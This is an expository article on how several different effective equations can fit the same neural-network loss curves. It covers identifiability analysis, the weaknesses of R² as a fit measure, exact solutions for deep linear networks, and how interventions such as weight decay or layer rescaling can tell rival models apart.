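# Many effective equations fitting the same training loss curves and learning trajectories

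## Training curves, effective equations and identifiability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts those weights step by step so that the function does some task better. Billions of weights may change during training, yet a plot of the network's error over time often has a simple shape, such as a smooth decline or a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. Researchers therefore look for effective equations, which have only a few variables and reproduce the curve without following every weight. Some of these equations fit very closely, but several that give quite different accounts of what happens inside the network can fit the same curve about equally well. When that happens, the fit alone gives little reason to believe one account over another.

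### How training produces a curve

The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number for how badly a network with weights $\theta$ performs on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers it in repeated steps. At each step the computer finds the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Theorists usually replace this rule with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps:

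$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta), \qquad t = \eta k.$$

Gradient flow replaces the discrete steps of gradient descent with a differential equation, which is easier to solve but can give a different result. Suppose a single weight $w$ has loss $hw^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weight flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step, whereas under gradient flow it shrinks smoothly to zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the largest curvature of a network's loss rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. An equation derived from gradient flow may not hold for such a run.

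Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. In the simplest version it adds a term to the flow, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda\theta$, with strength $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is tiny and training is very long, the training loss first falls to its final value. Only then does the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) shrink, while the loss stays flat.

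A loss curve records the training or test loss over time, while a learning trajectory is the path of any measured quantity, such as weights, outputs, norms, or accuracy on one skill. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) argue that a difference between two loss curves is neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in the underlying dynamics. They count two training processes as equivalent if an invertible change of variables turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. By this standard, the optimisation methods online mirror descent and online gradient descent are equivalent, though this is not obvious from their losses.

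The same group trained small networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Wider networks reached lower loss, but the loss curves did not show whether the extra units only allowed a finer solution or changed how training proceeded. The researchers then used the weight trajectories to estimate a set of characteristic rates, which should match when two training processes are equivalent. The rates for 5 units differed clearly from those for 40, while the rates for 10 were much closer to those for 40.

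### Three kinds of fit

The simplest thing to fit is a functional form, which is a formula for the curve itself, such as the power law $L(t) = L_\infty + At^{-\alpha}$. It does not describe the dynamics that produced the curve. Power laws describe how the final test loss of large networks falls with computing power, data and network size. As Simon and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows in general why these curves are power laws or what sets the exponent, and proposed explanations range from the geometry of the data to the structure of the task.

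A differential equation in a few variables can do more than describe a training curve. It ties the rate of change to the current state, so a researcher can start it from a different state and predict a run that nobody has tried. For example, $dx/dt = rx(1-x)$ produces an S-shaped curve, and $x$ might stand for the fraction of a skill that the network has acquired. A good fit would not show that anything in the network corresponds to $x$.

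The third option is to derive the model from the network's equations. The theorist starts with gradient flow, adds assumptions about the data and the initial weights, and reduces the system to a few variables defined in terms of the weights. This reduction can be exact, under suitable assumptions, for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations between layers. The rate constants then follow from the data and the learning rate, so the theorist has much less freedom to adjust them to fit the curve.

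Much published work falls between these options. For example, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a loss that is exactly quadratic in the weights and derives how noise and the learning-rate schedule should affect it. With one constant set to 0.21, the formula closely matches the loss curves of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on an image dataset, across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. A transformer's loss is not quadratic, and the argument for extending the formula requires the curvature to change slowly. The match is therefore good evidence that the formula summarizes how schedules affect the loss, but weaker evidence for the quadratic model behind it.

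### Mechanism and identifiability

Here, a mechanism is the set of internal variables and interactions that cause the learning and would respond to an intervention. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same values for everything the experimenter measured, so additional measurements can distinguish models that were previously equivalent.

Neural networks are unusually easy to measure. A cell biologist may have no way to measure half the variables in a model, but a network's update rule is explicit and, as Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. Variables are missing mostly because researchers left them out to simplify the description. Even complete access does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took trained networks small enough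 to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. They found several circuits that replicated the same behaviour and several algorithms that passed the same causal tests. They studied finished networks rather than training, but the same ambiguity affects a theory of training that aims to explain how "the" circuit forms.

Identifiability is the question of whether data determine the parameters of a single model. A parameter $p_i$ is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine it, that is, if $p_i = p'_i$ whenever two parameter sets $p$ and $p'$ give the same output. Often parameters are at best identifiable up to a symmetry, such as relabeling the hidden units. Practical identifiability also requires that finite, noisy data determine the parameter to a useful precision.

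The standard small example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -abx, \qquad x(t) = x(0)e^{-abt}.$$

If only $x$ is measured, $a=2$ and $b=3$ give the same curve as $a=1$ and $b=6$. The data determine the product $ab = 6$ but neither factor. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) uses the same model with different letters and emphasises that more data of the same kind cannot fix a structural failure of identifiability.

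The example describes training if $x$ is a single weight, $bx^2/2$ is its loss, and $a$ is the learning rate per unit of time. Someone who sees only $x$ cannot tell a high learning rate on a shallow loss from a low learning rate on a steep one. Measuring the loss as well would give $b$. Adding weight decay of known strength $\lambda$ would also help, because it changes the rate at which $x$ decays from $ab$ to $a(b+\lambda)$, and the increase $a\lambda$ gives $a$. Doubling the learning rate would not help, because it takes the decay rate from 6 to 12 however the original 6 divides between $a$ and $b$.

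*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) recommends checking whether a parameter is identifiable by fixing it at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the best fit obtained. For a structurally non-identifiable parameter, the plot is completely flat. For a practically non-identifiable one, it has a minimum, but on at least one side the fit never becomes bad enough to exclude extreme values. More measurements of the same quantities can fix practical non-identifiability but not structural non-identifiability. Even a structurally identifiable quantity can be very hard to recover in practice. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (Yang, 2026) proves that an exact loss curve can identify a certain network's starting point up to signs, but finds the recovery severely ill-conditioned,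 so minute errors in the curve become large errors in the recovered starting point.

Two equations, or two versions of one equation, can come to share a curve in several distinct ways:

- Symmetry: exchanging $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$ leaves the sum as it was, an example from Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*.
- Change of variables: if $x$ decays at rate 1 and the loss is $x^2$, the loss curve is $e^{-2t}$, exactly as if $x$ decayed at rate 2 and the loss were $x$.
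- Parameters that trade off: a larger $a$ makes up for a smaller $b$, as in the decay example.
- Averaging over hidden parts: when two quantities decay at the same rate and only their total is visible, moving some of the constant supply from one to the other changes nothing in the total, as *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) works out.
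- Differences smaller than the noise: the two predictions differ, but by less than the scatter in the measured loss.

Changes of variables need particular care with loss curves, because the loss is often an unknown function of the internal quantity that the effective equation describes. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, study this problem in general, for functions that only increase or only decrease. For pure decay, $dx/dt = -dx$ with $x>0$, neither the rate $d$ nor the function is identifiable. With a known constant supply, $dx/dt = 1 - dx$, both are identifiable. If the size of the supply is unknown, the data still determine $d$, but the supply and the function can be rescaled together without changing the predicted data.

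Intuitively, an unknown function stretches the $x$-axis but not the time axis. Near a steady state, any smooth function with nonzero slope is almost a straight line, so the measured quantity settles at the same exponential rate as the hidden one. Pure decay is the exception because its resting point, $x=0$, lies at the edge of the allowed range, where the function can be arbitrarily flat or steep. All this assumes ideal data from the full range of starting points, which a single training run does not provide.

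### Why a high R² does not choose between rivals

Papers often report the quality of a fit as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the fit}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}.$$

R² compares a fit with a very weak baseline, a horizontal line at the average value. A loss curve that falls from 5 to 0.1 is far from horizontal, so almost any formula of roughly the right shape will score near 1.

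Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, found that $R^2$ does little to distinguish between nonlinear models. They generated 26-point datasets from a three-parameter S-shaped formula, added noise of 0.1% to 4% of the data range, and fitted nine S-shaped formulas to each of 2,000 datasets per noise level. The average adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of parameters, stayed above 0.99 for all nine formulas at every noise level. At one low noise level, the true formula averaged 0.99998 and a wrong formula with the same number of parameters averaged 0.99958. On the same data, AICc, a score that combines likelihood with a penalty for each parameter, favoured the true formula by about 16 orders of magnitude.

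Adjusted $R^2$ selected the true formula in only 35–48% of datasets across low, medium and high noise. AICc selected it in more than 80% at low and medium noise, but in just 49% at high noise. These rates would probably be lower for training curves, because the simulated errors were independent, whereas successive loss values in a training run usually are not, and because one of the nine formulas was exactly right. AICc also cannot distinguish observationally equivalent models, except by preferring the one with fewer parameters.

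Roberts and Pashler make an older and broader objection to good fits in *How persuasive is a good fit*. They argue that a close fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or how likely other outcomes were. If a formula can match any falling curve, matching a particular one is no evidence for it. Pitt and Myung therefore want model selection to measure how well a fit generalises. For training curves, that means estimating the parameters on some runs and using them unchanged to predict the loss in other runs.

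Held-out prediction of this kind catches excess flexibility. It is much less useful for distinguishing rival mechanisms if the new runs resemble the old ones, because models that agreed on the old runs will mostly agree on the new ones. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters which are unidentifiable and unimportant under the fitting conditions can become critical when someone uses the model under other conditions. This makes forecasting riskier, but it also means that a new learning rate or initial weight scale may distinguish two rivals. The most informative intervention is one for which the rivals predict different responses.

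A fitted parameter may not measure what its name suggests, and an intervention can reveal the mismatch. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) fitted a differential equation with practice and forgetting terms to students' exercise logs from an online platform. The fitted "forgetting rates" of 39 topics had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty. Shuffling the order of each student's answers removed all information about forgetting over time, but the correlation barely changed (0.829, against 0.845 for the unshuffled version of that run). The model's steady state depends on the forgetting rate, so the fitted rates had absorbed each topic's error rate.

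Practice in these logs had essentially one intensity, so the data determine only products of the transfer strengths and the practice response, not the individual factors, as with $ab$. Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that a designed schedule makes all the parameters identifiable for two topics observed continuously and without noise. Rest periods isolate forgetting, and practising one topic at a time, at more than one intensity, separates the remaining factors. On synthetic data with such a schedule, they recovered the parameters to machine precision.

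## The S-shaped learning curve of deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are a good test case because theorists can derive their effective equation from the training rule, then check how much of the derivation someone could recover from the curve alone. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so extra layers don't let the network compute any new functions. However, they change how the network learns, because each layer's gradient contains the weights of the other layers. As a result, when the initial weights are small, the learning curve stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises rapidly.

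### From two weight matrices to a logistic curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two weight matrices, where the output is $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the training examples and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the average of $yx^\top$, where $y$ is the target. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

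$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_x), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_x)W_1^\top,$$

where the time constant $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

The first simplification is to assume whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so that $\Sigma_x = I$. Everything about the task that affects learning then sits in the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma_{yx}$. Its singular value decomposition is

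$$\Sigma_{yx} = USV^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal entries of $S$ are the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. A mode pairs one input direction with the output direction it predicts, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two are linked.

The second simplification concerns the initial weights. Suppose that $W_1 = RAV^\top$ and $W_2 = UBR^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are diagonal and $R$ is any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection of the hidden units. Substituting these into the flow shows that $A$ and $B$ stay diagonal, so the modes never interact. Each mode has one strength $a$ in the first layer and one strength $b$ in the second, and they obey

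$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab).$$

The network's output depends only on the product $u = ab$. By the product rule, $\tau\,du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If the layers are balanced, with $a=b$, then $a^2+b^2 = 2u$ and

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u(0)}.$$

This is the logistic curve. The factor $u$ makes early learning slow, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, which is small at first. The factor $s-u$ slows learning again near the end.

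Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u(0)} - 1\right).$$

With $s=1$, $\tau=1$ and $u(0)=0.001$, this is $\tfrac12\ln 999 \approx 3.45$. The mode reaches 10% of its final strength at $t\approx2.35$ and 90% at $t\approx4.55$. Its contribution to the loss, $(s-u)^2/2$, falls only from about 0.50 to 0.41 in the first 2.35 units of time, then to 0.005 over the next 2.2. Making $u(0)$ ten times smaller delays the rise by about 1.15 units without changing its shape. Stronger modes rise sooner because the waiting time is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

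Networks don't normally start in the aligned state that this derivation requires, so Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights, using 32 whitened input patterns with a tree-like set of target features. The logistic curves approximated the measured mode strengths well, though competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with a saturating nonlinearity also followed the curves, but the researchers thought this was probably specific to the task. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved a network with a single hidden unit and found a reason for the linear networks' agreement with the logistic curves. When the weights start very small and balanced, the hidden unit first turns towards the target direction while the output is still negligible, and only then grows along the logistic curve.

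The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to relax. The modes still evolve independently if the inputs vary along the same directions $V$ as the task, with variances $d$. Each mode then obeys $\tau\,du/dt = 2u(s-du)$, so it initially grows at rate $2s/\tau$, as with whitened inputs, but reaches a final strength of $s/d$. For general correlated inputs, *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes closed-form solutions as intractable. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) derives explicit solutions for generic Gaussian initial weights instead of special ones, but only in limiting regimes.

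### One weight can follow the same equation

The logistic equation came from two layers, but a model with one weight and no hidden layer satisfies it too. Take a single weight $u$ with loss $(s-u)^2/2$. Ordinary gradient flow would move it at speed $s-u$. Now suppose that its learning rate is proportional to its current size, so that it moves at speed $2u(s-u)/\tau$. This is exactly the two-layer equation. Dividing by $2u$ puts it in another form:

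$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12\ln u\right) = \frac{s-u}{\tau}.$$

Here, the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ determines how fast $\log u$ changes, whereas in ordinary gradient flow it determines how fast $u$ itself changes. Mathematicians call this a mirror flow because the gradient acts on a transformed version of the weight. In discrete time, each update multiplies $u$ by $e^{2\eta(s-u)}$.

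The two models predict the same output and loss at every moment, for every $s$, $\tau$ and $u(0)$, so repeating the run with a different learning rate, task strength or starting value would not distinguish them. Kunin and colleagues show that the equivalence extends well beyond one mode. For suitably structured initial weights, the product of the two layers follows a self-contained equation, and its singular values follow a mirror flow. The layers affect that equation only by determining how fast each part of the product moves.

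Other models also lead to the logistic equation. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) gives a general condition under which models built on the matrix $WW^\top$ split into independent logistic modes, with the linear-network solution as a special case. A logistic fit is therefore evidence that growth is proportional to current strength and saturates, but it does not establish that the network has two layers.

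Interventions on the separate layers distinguish the models. Suppose $s=\tau=1$ and training has reached $a=b=0.5$, so $u=0.25$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged but raises $a^2+b^2$ from 0.5 to 1.0625, so the mode immediately grows about twice as fast. If the second layer is frozen instead, the growth rate immediately halves and $u$ then approaches its final value exponentially. The one-weight model has no equivalent of either intervention.

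Weight decay can distinguish the two-layer network from the single weight without access to the layers. If both layers decay at rate $\lambda$, the two-layer equation (with $\tau=1$) becomes $du/dt = 2u(s-\lambda-u)$. Adding the same decay to the single weight gives $du/dt = 2u(s-\lambda/2-u)$. With $s=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the two-layer network settles at $u=0.8$ and the single weight at $u=0.9$.

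### What the loss does not determine

For the full network, the loss is

$$L(t) = L_{\min} + \tfrac12\sum_\alpha\bigl(s_\alpha - u_\alpha(t)\bigr)^2,$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the error that no linear map can remove. The matrices $R$, $U$ and $V$ do not appear in this formula, so any change to them that keeps the singular values and starting strengths leaves the whole curve as it was.

Changing $R$ rotates the hidden units, so each one can respond to a different mixture of inputs while the next layer undoes the rotation. Even measuring the complete input-output function at every step would not determine $R$. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of initial weights and a full-rank function, the function determines both weight matrices only up to an orthogonal transformation, which may vary over time.

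Changing $U$ and $V$ changes the task. One network might first learn which features separate plants from animals and later which separate birds from fish. Another might learn them in the opposite order. If the stronger distinction has $s=2$ and the weaker $s=1$ in both cases, and the starting strengths match, the loss curves are identical. To tell which distinction a drop in the loss corresponds to, you need the network's outputs or its error on separate groups of examples.

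Researchers often divide the loss by its initial value, and this loses something more. With $v=u/s$, the logistic equation becomes

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{2s}{\tau}v(1-v),$$

which contains only the ratio $s/\tau$ and the relative starting point $u(0)/s$. The values $s=2$, $\tau=2$, $u(0)=0.002$ therefore give the same normalised curve as $s=1$, $\tau=1$, $u(0)=0.001$. In this case the raw loss resolves the ambiguity, because it starts near 2 in one case and near 0.5 in the other. So does knowing the learning rate, which fixes $\tau$.

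### Depth and imbalance change the shape

The loss curve of a single mode does contain some information about the layers. Take $N$ weight matrices whose strengths for this mode all equal $a$, so that $u=a^N$. Each strength changes at rate $a^{N-1}(s-u)/\tau$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = N u^{2-2/N}(s-u).$$

For $N=1$ this equation gives an exponential approach to $s$, for $N=2$ it is the logistic equation, and for $N=3$ the speed is $3u^{4/3}(s-u)$. Starting from the same small $u(0)$, $u$ stays small for longer in a deeper network and then rises more abruptly. With $s=\tau=1$ and $u(0)=0.001$, a three-layer network reaches the halfway point at about $t=9.1$, compared with $t=3.45$ for a two-layer network.

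The waiting time alone does not identify the depth, since a two-layer network that starts near $u(0)=10^{-8}$ has the same waiting time. Total training time does not identify it either when the learning rate is tuned for each depth. Saxe and colleagues tuned it this way for linear networks with up to 100 layers of units, trained on handwritten digits, and found that the number of training steps levelled off as depth increased.

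Two layers of unequal strength produce another family of curves. The difference $a^2-b^2=c$ stays constant under gradient flow, because both $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at rate $2ab(s-ab)/\tau$. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2=(a^2-b^2)^2+4a^2b^2$, the mode obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

When $c=0$, this is the logistic equation. When $|c|$ is much larger than $s$, the square root is nearly constant and $u$ approaches $s$ exponentially, at rate $|c|/\tau$. Strong and weak modes then learn at almost the same rate.

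Changing this constant moves the network from the rich regime, in which internal features change substantially, to the lazy regime, in which they stay almost fixed. When the first layer's weights are much larger than the second's, the hidden features barely move and the second layer does nearly all the learning. A network can also be partly in each regime. Differentiating the speed shows that a mode can accelerate only if $|c|<s/\sqrt2$, so at $c=0.5$ a mode with $s=1$ can still have an S-shaped rise, while one with $s=0.5$ cannot.

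A simple measure of the curve's shape is the time a mode takes to go from 10% to 50% of its final strength, divided by the time it takes to go from 50% to 90%. This ratio does not depend on $\tau$, or on the starting value if that is below 10%. In the table, it does not depend on $s$ either. For a single mode with a known $L_{\min}$, the 10%, 50% and 90% points are where the removable loss has fallen to 81%, 25% and 1% of $s^2/2$.

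| Network | Speed of $u$, with $\tau=1$ | Strength at fastest growth | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | $s-u$ | growth only slows | 0.37 |
| Two layers, $c=s$ | $\sqrt{s^2+4u^2}(s-u)$ | growth only slows | 0.55 |
| Two balanced layers | $2u(s-u)$ | 50% of $s$ | 1 |
| Three balanced layers | $3u^{4/3}(s-u)$ | 57% of $s$ | 1.46 |
| Four balanced layers | $4u^{3/2}(s-u)$ | 60% of $s$ | 1.77 |

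A clean curve from one mode can easily distinguish these cases. It measures how the speed depends on $u$, but inferring the number of layers from that requires assuming balance. Suppose a three-layer network has one heavy layer with strength $C$ and two light, equal ones. The heavy layer hardly changes, and the speed is close to $2Cu(s-u)$, which gives a faster logistic curve. A one-weight model can also reproduce every row of the table if its learning rate depends on $u$ in the right way.

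We can't tell which layer is heavier even from the exact value of $|c|$, because the equation contains only $c^2$. This ambiguity depends on the aligned start. In the single-hidden-unit network that Kunin and colleagues solved, when the output weight is heavy, the input weights turn quickly towards the target, and the output then approaches it exponentially. When the input weights are heavy, the network first fits what it can along their initial direction and then turns them very slowly, so the loss can fall a second time after a delay.

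### When many modes share one loss curve

An ordinary loss curve is the sum of contributions from many modes, and individual steps are visible only if they are far enough apart in time. Two balanced modes with $s=1$ and $s=0.9$, both starting at 0.001, reach their halfway points at $t=3.45$ and $t=3.78$. Each takes more than two units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, so the two steps overlap and the loss shows a single drop.

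A training loss that plateaus and then drops rules out a one-layer linear network trained by gradient flow, however much its modes overlap. The loss of such a network is a constant plus a sum of decaying exponentials, which always falls fastest at the start. A smooth curve rules out much less. Suppose the singular values are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ and all modes start at the same tiny strength. For any depth of two or more, the time to learn mode $k$ is roughly proportional to $k$, ignoring logarithms, and the modes not yet learned at time $t$ contribute a loss of roughly $1/t$. Two-layer and five-layer networks therefore follow nearly the same power law, although the learning curves of their individual modes have visibly different shapes.

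Depth can reappear when the modes affect one another's speed. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with one output and inputs whose variances follow a power law. They describe the task by an exponent $p$: the part of the target signal carried by input directions with variance below $\lambda$ shrinks as $\lambda^p$. In this setting, growth along the easily learned directions enlarges the weights that all directions share, which speeds up the rest. At late times the loss falls as $t^{-q}$, with

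$$q = \frac{pN}{1+p(N-1)} \quad \text{for } p<1, \qquad q=p \quad \text{for } p>1.$$

Depth does not affect the exponent when $p>1$, because the overall weight of the learned function stops growing. An earlier analysis by Bordelon and Pehlevan found that depth had no effect for any task, and Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to its use of a two-layer growth formula for deeper networks.

For difficult tasks the exponent depends on both depth and data, so different combinations of the two can produce the same exponent. An observed exponent of 0.75 fits one layer with $p=0.75$, two layers with $p=0.6$, or three with $p=0.5$. But $p$ is a property of the data, so a researcher can calculate it from the input covariance and the target without training anything. The researcher can also check the depth by recording the norm of the learned input-output map, $\|\theta\|$, during training. If time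 is rescaled to advance at the rate $\|\theta\|^{2-2/N}$, the same factor as in the single-mode equation, the loss falls with exponent $p$ at every depth $N$.

Watanabe and colleagues tried this on a regression task built from images, with $p\approx0.48$. Deeper linear networks had steeper loss curves, and the curves nearly coincided after the change of clock. The exponents are harder to use on a network of ordinary size. In simulations with standard initial weights, the fitted values approached the formula's values only as the number of input dimensions grew, and more slowly for deeper networks. If a fitted exponent is lower than the formula predicts for three layers, the network may still have three layers but too few input dimensions.

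### The same function with different hidden representations

Even a complete record of the function is not enough to determine much about the hidden layer unless something restricts the weights, because replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the weights that let a two-layer linear network fit a dataset as well as any linear map can. They compared hidden layers using the representational similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden units does not change this matrix, but applying a general $Q$ does.

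Without restrictions on the solution, the similarity matrix can be almost anything. To demonstrate this, the researchers chose weights that made the hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solved a task about a hierarchy of items. But the data uniquely determine the similarity matrix for solutions that minimise the total squared weights. The same is true for solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. For whitened inputs, these two classes of solutions are the same.

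The balanced logistic solution ends with $a=b=\sqrt s$ in every mode, which is exactly the minimum-weight solution. So the history of training supplies information that the final function lacks: someone who knows that the weights started aligned and balanced can predict the similarity matrix, though not the activations of individual units. Dominé and colleagues show how this changes with imbalance. The first layer's squared strength at the end of training is

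$$a^2 = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2+4s^2}+c\right).$$

For two modes with $s=2$ and $s=1$, the ratio of these squared strengths is 2 in a balanced network. With a heavy first layer, $c=10$, the ratio is 1.03, so the hidden layer represents both input directions almost equally and reflects little of the task's structure. With a heavy second layer, $c=-10$, the hidden activations are small, but the ratio is 3.9. If the networks with $c=10$ and $c=-10$ start aligned and with the same $u(0)$, their loss curves are identical, but one measurement of hidden similarity distinguishes the two networks.

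Common methods of comparing networks can miss such differences or misread them. Braun and colleagues tested how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The score depended mainly on which class of solution each network belonged to, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Correlations between similarity matrices were also unreliable for unrestricted solutions, because they fluctuated as the weights drifted among settings with the same output. Nonlinear networks can have this freedom too. They also reshaped the hidden activations of a nonlinear digit classifier without changing any of its predicted classes on the training set.

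Adding random noise to the weights can distinguish networks that compute the same function, but adding it to the inputs cannot, because the extra loss then depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. For weight noise of equal size in both layers, and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the formula in Dominé and colleagues gives a leading extra loss proportional to the sum of $a^2+b^2$ over the modes, the same quantity that set the speed of learning. For a mode with $s=1$, this quantity is 2 in a balanced network and 10.2 when $|c|=10$, so the same weight noise adds about five times as much loss in the unbalanced network.

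A recent extension of the exact solutions follows the hidden geometry during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects with two binary properties, shape and colour. They measure whether the hidden direction from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones, using the cosine of the angle between the two directions. To get an exact solution, they assume symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum for the current hidden layer. The final cosine is then

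$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the strengths of the shape-colour interaction relative to shape alone, in the inputs and in the targets.

With $\nu_x\nu_y=0.25$, every nonzero initial weight scale leads to the same final cosine, one third, but the path there depends on the scale. From very small weights, the network learns shape long before the interaction, so the cosine rises close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial scale. From large weights, a cosine that starts below one third never rises much above it. Yang and colleagues found the same dependence of the peak cosine on initial scale in small convolutional networks. In the solvable model, recovering the initial scale from the cosine requires measurements during training, because the final value is the same for every scale.

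## A two-constant equation that fits many architectures

The exact solutions for linear networks depend on the architecture, so anyone who adds a nonlinearity has to start the derivation again. To avoid this, van Rossem and Saxe derived equations that leave out the architecture in *When Representations Align* (2024). The equations describe how a network learns to tell two examples apart. With only two adjustable constants, they fit the learning trajectories of many kinds of network.

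### Two examples and two smooth maps

Cutting a network at a hidden layer splits it into an encoder, which turns each input into hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns those activations into an output. Suppose the network trains on two examples whose inputs differ by $\Delta x$ and whose targets differ by $\Delta y$. If both parts are smooth and the two sets of hidden activations are close together, each part is almost linear in that small region, so a matrix $D_h$ can describe the encoder and a matrix $D_y$ the decoder. The hidden activations then differ by $\Delta h = D_h\Delta x$, the outputs differ by $\Delta\hat y = D_y\Delta h$, and a vector $\bar y$ gives the output at the midpoint.

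Gradient descent really changes the weights inside the encoder and decoder, and the effect on $D_h$ and $D_y$ depends on the architecture. The main modelling assumption is that a large, flexible network behaves as if gradient descent acted directly on the two matrices:

$$\frac{dD_h}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\tau_h}\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_h}, \qquad \frac{dD_y}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\tau_y}\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_y}.$$

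The midpoint output follows an equation of the same kind with its own constant, $\tau_{\bar y}$. The architecture affects these equations only through their constants, whose inverses are effective learning rates.

The effective learning rates need not stay constant. Cutting a balanced four-layer linear network in the middle gives an encoder of strength $A$ and a decoder of strength $B$. By the product rule, $dA/dt = (2A/\tau)\,B(s-AB)$, so the encoder's effective learning rate is $2A/\tau$, which grows with $A$. It would be constant only if each half had a single layer.

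Van Rossem and Saxe point out that their equations are the same as those of a two-layer linear network with a bias (a constant added to the output) and a different learning rate for each layer. In their theory, however, $D_h$ and $D_y$ are local summaries of two maps that may each contain many nonlinear layers.

To simplify further, they consider only solutions in which the hidden activations move directly together or apart, without rotating. The system then reduces to three numbers: the squared hidden distance $r=\|\Delta h\|^2$, the squared output distance $q=\|\Delta\hat y\|^2$, and an alignment $w = q-\Delta\hat y\cdot\Delta y$. With $X=\|\Delta x\|^2$ and $Y=\|\Delta y\|^2$,

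$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dr}{dt} &= -\frac{X}{\tau_h}w,\\
\frac{dq}{dt} &= -w\left(\frac{r}{\tau_y}+\frac{Xq}{\tau_h r}\right),\\
\frac{dw}{dt} &= -\frac{r}{2\tau_y}(3w-q+Y)-\frac{X}{2\tau_h}\frac{(q+w)w}{r}.
\end{aligned}$$

When the outputs differ in the right direction but by too little, $w$ is negative and the hidden activations move apart. Once the outputs differ by the right amount, $w=0$ and learning stops. If the initial weights are small, all three variables start small, so learning begins with a plateau.

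### What the two constants measure

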